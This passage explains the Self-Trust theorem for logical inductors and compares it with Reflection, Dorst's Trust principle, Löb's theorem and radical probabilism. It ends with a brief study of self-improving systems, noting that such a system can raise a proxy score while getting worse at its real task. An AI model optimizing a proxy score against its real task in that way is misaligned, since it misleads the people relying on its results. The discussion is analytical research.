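A trade shows roughly why. A bundle pays 1_A × W and costs its holder p × W, and on day f(n) it is worth at least about zero. If its price on day n were clearly below zero again and again, a trader could collect money for taking the bundle on day n and get rid of it on day f(n) at almost no cost. By holding one bundle at a time, the trader would make unlimited gains at limited risk, which the criterion forbids. The condition on deferral functions matters because on day f(n) the trader has to work out quickly which bundle to get rid of.

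Van Fraassen's bookmaker used much the same trade in the Table Hands case. But the theorem shows only that prices no efficient trader can exploit have a form of self-trust, so it doesn't depend on the disputed claim that people who lose such bets are irrational.

### Sentences about their own later probability

Van Fraassen set aside self-referential sentences, but Garrabrant and co-authors could not. The logician Kurt Gödel showed how to write such sentences in the language of arithmetic, and a logical inductor has to assign a probability to every sentence in that language.

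Let L be the sentence "my later probability for this sentence is below 0.5". If the later probability is 0.3, L is true, so its present probability given that value should be 1. If the later probability is 0.5 or 0.9, L is false, so its present probability should be 0. Exact Reflection fails for L at every value from 0 to 1, because the present probability given a later value should always be 0 or 1 and never equals that value. Reflection with a sharp threshold also fails, because L is certainly false given a later probability of at least 0.5.

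Garrabrant and colleagues regard this as the right result. A reasoner who learns the exact value of its later probability has information that its later self could not use in forming that probability, so it can make a better estimate. It is hard to allow for this without giving up trust in the later self altogether.

The solution depends on how the inductor prices such sentences on the day they refer to. If traders could buy L whenever it cost less than 50 cents and sell it otherwise, no price would balance their orders, because L would be true and worth buying below 50 cents but false and worth selling at any other price. Requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the price removes the problem, since a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. In an early draft of *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and co-authors interpret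 this requirement as giving traders only finite-precision access to the prices.

Theorem 4.11.2, called Paradox Resistance, shows that if each sentence in a sequence is true exactly when its own price on day n is below p, then the prices on those days approach p. If p is 0.8, the price ends up so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side it will fall on. The paper compares this to a person whose friend has a very precise brain scanner and asks how likely it is that, at ten tomorrow morning, the person's credence in this very claim will be below 80 percent. Growing confidence would make the claim false and growing doubt would make it true, so the person's credence hovers around 80 percent.

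The later probability of L therefore approaches 0.5, and so does its present probability. Suppose the later probability is sure to lie within 0.001 of 0.5. The inductor gives the sharp condition "at least 0.5" a probability of about 0.5, because the condition holds exactly when L is false. The right side of the inequality is then about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while the left side is 0, and the gap does not shrink as the later probability approaches 0.5. With a continuous indicator of width 0.1, a later probability of at most 0.501 has a weight of at most 0.01. The right side is then at most 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, and it shrinks to zero as the later probability approaches 0.5.

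With a threshold of 0.4 and a width of 0.05, every later probability near 0.5 has full weight. The two sides of the inequality are then about 0.5 and 0.4, so it holds easily. The inductor's probability for L is close to 0 conditional on its later probability being exactly 0.5, but about 0.5 conditional on its later probability being very close to 0.5.

Theorem 4.12.3 uses the same device to recover something much nearer to van Fraassen's formula. Applied to sentences, it gives

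E_now(1_A × w) ≈ E_now(Cr_later(A_n) × w)

for any weight w between 0 and 1 that a program can efficiently specify as a continuous function of the prices up to day f(n). Choose a w that is positive only if the later probability lies within 0.01 of some value r, and that rises and falls gradually inside this band. Wherever the weight counts, Cr_later(A_n) is then within 0.01 of r. Dividing both sides by E_now(w) shows that the present probability of A_n, given a later probability of about r, is itself about r, to within 0.01 and a vanishing error. The band can be as narrow as one likes, but it cannot shrink to a single point. This seems a small concession, since people rarely know their future credences to many decimal places.

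### Finite times and rare conditions

The other limits are more serious. Theorem 4.6.1 shows that a logical inductor remains one after any change to its prices on finitely many days, even the first billion. The paper's example is to ruin its beliefs on the 23rd day by setting every price to zero. A reasoner under the influence of something like LSQ on day 23 could therefore still meet the criterion, and the Self-Trust theorem does not settle what attitude it would take on day 22 to its beliefs the next day. No one could tell from a finite record of prices that the guarantee had begun to hold.

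The Self-Trust theorem also gives no date by which the error will be small, and a related result in the paper suggests that useful dates will be hard to find. Suppose a computable rule gave, for every theorem and every margin of error, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. A program could then determine whether any given sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking whether the price ever falls outside a margin after the day the rule gives for it. A sentence without a proof would eventually fail this check for some margin, because its price settles below $1. But no program can determine this for every sentence, so no such rule exists. This result concerns the prices of individual theorems and does not rule out a computable bound on the error in Self-Trust, but Garrabrant and co-authors do not offer a useful one.

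The guarantee applies to sequences of sentences, so it doesn't constrain a logical inductor's attitude to one sentence on one day. On day 1,000, the inductor may have any attitude to its later probability for Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The theorem does apply to a sequence that repeats the conjecture every day, but this case is less interesting. The probability of any fixed sentence converges anyway, so its earlier and later probabilities agree in the end.

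Finally, the theorem bounds the error before division by the probability of the condition, and that division magnifies the error. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the error is 0.01. If the expected weight is 0.5, the left side is at least 0.35 − 0.01 = 0.34, and dividing by 0.5 gives a conditional probability of at least 0.68. The error has grown only to 0.02. But if the expected weight is 0.005, the right side is 0.0035, which is smaller than the error, so the inequality would hold even if the conditional probability were 0.

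The magnified error still shrinks to zero if the expected weight stays above some fixed level as n grows, but it may never become small if the weight shrinks too. The weight may well shrink when a reasoner is almost sure a sentence is false and considers what to think if it later comes to believe it, so the theorem is least helpful for the changes of mind that the reasoner considers most unlikely.

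## What the theorem means for reasoners that rely on their later selves (since 2016)

Most counterexamples to Reflection involve a later belief that will seem more trustworthy at the time than it is. A logical inductor avoids some of them because of the model's assumptions about its evidence, and others because traders would profit from the error. The Self-Trust theorem does not cover the rest, which include LSQ.

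### The counterexamples

The later probabilities in the theorem are values of a mathematical function, determined by the inductor's program and its supply of theorems whether or not any computer calculates them. If a cosmic ray makes a computer running the program print 0.99 for a sentence when the correct output is 0.02, the theorem applies to the 0.02 and gives the inductor no reason to trust the printed number.

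A programmer could also write the drug's effect into the program, so that the function itself gives absurd prices on certain days. If "1 + 1 = 2" cost nothing on every hundredth day forever, a trader could buy it on those days and make unlimited profits, so the program would not be a logical inductor. But the criterion allows absurd prices on finitely many days, so a program that simulates a single dose could still be a logical inductor.

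Forgetting is different because the prover never removes a sentence from its list. Garrabrant and co-authors note that the list could include observations, such as webcam output, so Talbott's spaghetti diner has a rough counterpart. Suppose the list records each spaghetti dinner on the day it happens, and the price of that sentence always falls from nearly $1 to 10 cents within a year. A trader who buys at 10 cents gains 90 cents a share at no risk, because the sentence is still on the list. The inductor therefore cannot keep forgetting. The Shangri-La traveler has no counterpart, because nothing in the model corresponds to the monks, who might have replaced the record.

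Persi's listener treats a good but fallible sign as conclusive. If an inductor kept pricing sentences at $1 because of a sign that is right 95 percent of the time, a trader could sell 100 shares in them for $100 and expect to pay out only $95 once the prover had settled them. Such trading protects the inductor only against repeated errors that the prover eventually exposes, so a single encounter with Persi could still mislead it.

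Briggs's Qualified Reflection applies to people who are certain that their future evidence will be true and that they will conditionalize on it. A logical inductor's evidence is a list of theorems, which are true if the axioms are sound and the observations are accurate. But an inductor does not simply conditionalize. It may change a price because it has had longer to compute, and when a relevant theorem arrives, the new price need not equal the old conditional price. The requirement that prices not be exploitable replaces Briggs's condition about conditionalizing.

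An inductor also doesn't need to be certain about itself. Unlike the person who wrongly suspects there is LSQ in their coffee, an inductor can't wrongly suspect its own program forever, because its later prices are among the mathematical facts it learns to predict.

A physical agent needs more than this, because all it will have tomorrow is a printed number. Suppose it is considering the possibility that its computer will print 0.95 for A. On that supposition, it gives a probability of 0.9 that the computer is working properly, and it would give A a probability of 0.2 if the computer were faulty. Its present probability for A on that supposition should be about

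0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875.

In Briggs's terms, the expected departure from good updating, D, is 0.95 − 0.875 = 0.075. The theorem can support only the 0.95. The 0.9 is a judgment about hardware, drugs and whoever has access to the machine. For someone certain to take LSQ, that figure would be 0.

### Dorst's Trust

The philosopher Kevin Dorst, in *Evidence*, arrived at a similar threshold principle from a different problem, which is that people are often unsure what their evidence supports. For example, someone who thinks one spoon is longer than another should become less confident on learning that an equally well-informed colleague disagrees. That makes sense only if the person might have misjudged the evidence and lets their views about what it supports guide their views about the spoons.

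Let P(A) be the credence in A that a person's evidence supports, whatever it is. The simplest form of Trust is

P(A, given that P(A) ≥ t) ≥ t.

In words: on the supposition that the evidence supports a credence of at least t in A, one should have a credence of at least t in A. The full principle requires the same thing after any further supposition B:

P(A, given B and that P(A given B) ≥ t) ≥ t.

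Dorst considers Reflection too strong for this purpose. Suppose that Imani and a colleague share their evidence, and that one of them has exactly the credences it supports. Imani is certain that she is the one, while the colleague thinks it equally likely to be either of them. If the supported credence in "Imani is the one" is 0.5, the colleague must be the one, since Imani's credence is 1. On that supposition, the colleague's credence that Imani is the one should be 0, but Reflection requires 0.5. Dorst proves more generally that Reflection rules out any uncertainty about what one's evidence supports. Trust allows such uncertainty. In this example, it requires only that the colleague's credence be at least 0.5 on the supposition that the supported credence is at least 0.5. That supposition holds whichever of them is the one, so the colleague's credence stays at 0.5, which is high enough.

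Adam Elga's New Reflection (2013) avoids the problem by taking into account what the supposition itself reveals. People who learn which credences their evidence supports should update those credences on that fact and adopt the result. This gives the right answer about Imani, but Dorst finds it too weak. In his example, either Sybil or Phan has the supported credences, and each is 90 percent sure that it is the other. They would agree about everything if they learned which of them it was, so they satisfy New Reflection. But whichever of them it is, the evidence supports a credence of 0.9 that it is the other. Anyone who used the supported credences to bet at even odds on which of them it was would be certain to lose.

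The case of Sybil and Phan resembles that of the insane reasoner who will believe A exactly when A is false. In both cases, the failure appears when we suppose that a credence meets a threshold. If the supported credence that it is Phan is at least 0.9, then it is certainly Sybil, so the credence in Phan on that supposition is 0 and Trust fails.

Dorst also proves that people must satisfy Trust if they always expect decisions based on free evidence to be at least as good as any option they could pick without it. He proves the converse for a wide class of models and conjectures that it holds in general.

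Trust and the Self-Trust theorem have a similar form and share a consequence. By Trust, a person who is 90 percent sure that the evidence supports a credence of at least 0.9 in A must have a credence of at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in A. For an inductor, if the expected weight on later probabilities above 0.9 is 0.9, then the present probability of A must also be at least 0.81, apart from a vanishing error. In both cases, exact Reflection fails because supposing an exact value can provide information that was not available when that value was formed.

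However, Trust and the theorem are alike only in form. Trust uses sharp thresholds, and an inductor violates it for the self-referential sentence L. The theorem's gradual threshold is an average of sharp ones, so trust at every sharp threshold would imply the theorem's inequality, but the converse is false. An inductor also satisfies a close approximation to Reflection within narrow bands, which is more than Trust requires. Finally, Dorst is concerned with what evidence supports, while the theorem is about what a program will output.

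Dorst extends Trust to later evidence as long as it includes everything in the present evidence. The inductor's growing list meets a similar condition. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) considers an agent that keeps some conclusions even though its self-assessment rejects them. In its example, the agent keeps 101 such conclusions, of which 57 are sound and 44 defective. Deferring to the self-assessment would remove them all. A self-assessment that is highly reliable overall can still do badly on these cases, because the agent may have kept the conclusions in response to information that the assessment can't use. The paper recommends re-examining a rejected conclusion rather than automatically withdrawing it. The same advice seems right for a later self that has lost information and so doesn't meet Dorst's condition.

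### Löb's theorem

Self-trust became a research goal because of a problem in logic. Suppose a reasoner accepts only what it can prove from a fixed set of axioms. To trust its own proofs, it would have to accept, for every sentence A, that if it proves A then A is true. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, shows that a consistent theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove this only for the sentences it already proves. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, such a reasoner can trust itself about a question only when it already has the answer.

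The argument uses a self-referential sentence. Let A be any claim, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and let S be the sentence "if the theory proves S, then A". Suppose the theory proves "if the theory proves A, then A".

1. If the theory proves S, it also proves that it proves S, because a proof is something it can check. From these two facts and the content of S, it then proves A.
2. The theory can follow this reasoning. By its trust in its own proofs of A, it concludes that if it proves S, then A is true.
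3. That conclusion is S itself, so the theory has now proved S.
4. It can check that it has done so, and it therefore concludes A.

The theory has proved Goldbach's conjecture without any check of even numbers. A could be any claim, including 0 = 1, so a theory that trusted all its own proofs would be inconsistent. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that when A is a contradiction, the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. The problem also arises outside formal proof. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, shows that it affects the most popular logics of knowledge and belief when agents can reason about sentences like S, and offers two alternatives that avoid it.

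In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what this means for an agent that builds its own successors. Suppose the agent will hand over control only if it can prove that the successor's conclusions are true. If the successor uses the same axioms, Löb's theorem prevents the agent from proving this. The agent may be able to approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. Researchers call agents that can approve successors like themselves "tiling agents", because the same design repeats in each generation.

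Paul Christiano and co-authors took another approach in the same year by studying reasoners that assign probabilities to statements, including statements about those probabilities. Such reasoners therefore need not be certain that every conclusion they reach is true. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this probabilistic reflection as a partial way around Löb's obstacle.

A logical inductor is an algorithm that a computer could in principle run, and it trusts its own conclusions in a precise sense. It satisfies something close to "if I will give A a high probability, then A is probably true", rather than "if I prove A, then A is true". This avoids Löb's theorem because the trust is approximate and concerns probability instead of proof.

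An inductor never becomes certain that its own axioms are consistent. If they are, however, its day-n price for the sentence "no proof of a contradiction from these axioms has fewer than 10 to the power n symbols" approaches $1 as n grows. The same is true for any other computable limit on length, however fast it grows. An algorithm that assumed consistency until someone found a contradiction could do as well, but an inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent theories. If a program can efficiently list such theories, the inductor's day-n price for the claim that the nth theory is consistent approaches zero, even when the shortest proofs of a contradiction are extremely long.

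The price of the unrestricted claim that the axioms of arithmetic are consistent settles strictly between $0 and $1, because those axioms neither prove nor refute it. Similarly, standard set theory can prove the consistency of any finite selection of its axioms, but not of all of them together. The Self-Trust theorem assumes that the inductor's axioms are consistent, so the inductor comes to trust its later probabilities without ever being certain of the assumption that guarantees this trust. That seems acceptable, since mathematicians are in much the same position.

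The theorem also doesn't extend to a successor with a different program. Two logical inductors with the same axioms can converge to different probabilities for sentences that the axioms leave open, and neither has to trust the other about them, even if the other has computed for much longer. For AI systems that modify themselves, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. It argues that such systems need an accurate model of how they process inputs, make mistakes and respond to their own modifications. A physical agent would need such a model to estimate a figure like the 0.9 in the earlier example.

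### Trusting a process of thought

Abram Demski connects logical induction with the radical probabilism of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Jeffrey held that people can rationally change their beliefs without conditionalizing on something learned with certainty. The betting argument for conditionalization assumes that the bookmaker knows in advance how the bettor will revise their beliefs. The argument need not apply to bettors who cannot foresee their own revisions because they have not yet done the thinking.

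Demski argues that even with this freedom, radical probabilists trust their later beliefs only if those beliefs result from a process of thought they regard as good. A change of mind caused by a psychedelic pill does not qualify, because the pill interrupts that process. Nor can they switch to someone else's process halfway through just because it is also rational, since two rational people need not trust each other.

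Van Fraassen dealt with LSQ similarly, by denying that a person who has lost control of their mind is expressing opinions at all. Demski's version seems better because it asks how a belief came about, but it still has to distinguish continuing a process from interrupting it. For a logical inductor, that distinction is defined by its program. People have no such program, and Demski concedes that they cannot say exactly what counts as a good continuation of their own thinking. He also concedes that this kind of trust is a sensible interpretation of the axioms of radical probabilism and does not follow from them.

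Demski uses bets to prove that present credence must equal expected later credence. Suppose a bettor has a credence of 0.6 in A but expects it to be 0.5 tomorrow. A bookmaker sells the bettor a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if A is true. The bookmaker also pays the bettor 50 cents for a promise to pay, tomorrow, a dollar amount equal to the bettor's credence in A at that time. Tomorrow the bookmaker uses that payment to buy back the ticket at the bettor's new price, and keeps 10 cents whatever the new credence is.

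A critic objected that the bettor can manipulate the second bet. A bettor who has sold the promise owes less if their credence falls, which gives them a motive to lower it. A fair price for the promise then depends on what they intend to do and on what they expect to learn. The proof also assumes that the bettor has a model of their own future beliefs. Manipulation is a problem beyond Demski's proof, because arguments for Reflection commonly use bets that depend on the bettor's later credences. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026), for example, still derives the exact principle from the prices a gambler sets for such bets.

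Demski replied that logical induction deals with the objection. This seems right for the inductor, since the algorithm sets prices that no efficient trader can exploit and has no other goal that depends on how the bets turn out. The objection still applies to an agent with goals, which might benefit from changing its beliefs.

### Beliefs and actions

A logical inductor has no goals and makes no decisions. Garrabrant and colleagues list this among its drawbacks, and add that it does not choose what to reason about. Nobody can direct its computation toward Goldbach's conjecture, for example. Some researchers have designed model agents that consult an inductor. In some cases these agents learn to predict their own actions sensibly, but the Self-Trust theorem does not show that they will act well.

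To rely on a later self's actions, people have to trust its goals and self-control as well as its beliefs. A smoker may be sure that next year they will have accurate beliefs about the dangers of smoking, and still expect to smoke. Dorst's result about the value of evidence sets such problems aside by assuming that a person will choose the option the evidence supports, and that getting the evidence does not change what they value. It also assumes that getting the evidence costs nothing.

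Another difficulty concerns the options an agent will not take. Suppose an agent's program, given a certain input, will turn left. "The program turns right" is then a false mathematical statement, and an inductor's probability for it should approach zero. But to choose well, the agent must consider what would happen if it turned right, and there is no guarantee that the inductor's conditional probabilities are reasonable when the condition is false. *Logical Induction* illustrates this with Fermat's last theorem. In 1993 a mathematician could say something sensible about what would follow if the theorem were false. Once the theorem was proved, its falsehood implied every statement, including 1 = 2.

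Changes to the agent itself add another risk. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) is a design for a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is worthwhile by a measure the designer supplies. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that a self-improving system can get worse at its real task without any change in its goals, because the score it tries to raise only approximates that task. If such a system consulted a logical inductor before each rewrite, the inductor could correctly predict each time that the score would rise, even as the system got worse at the task.
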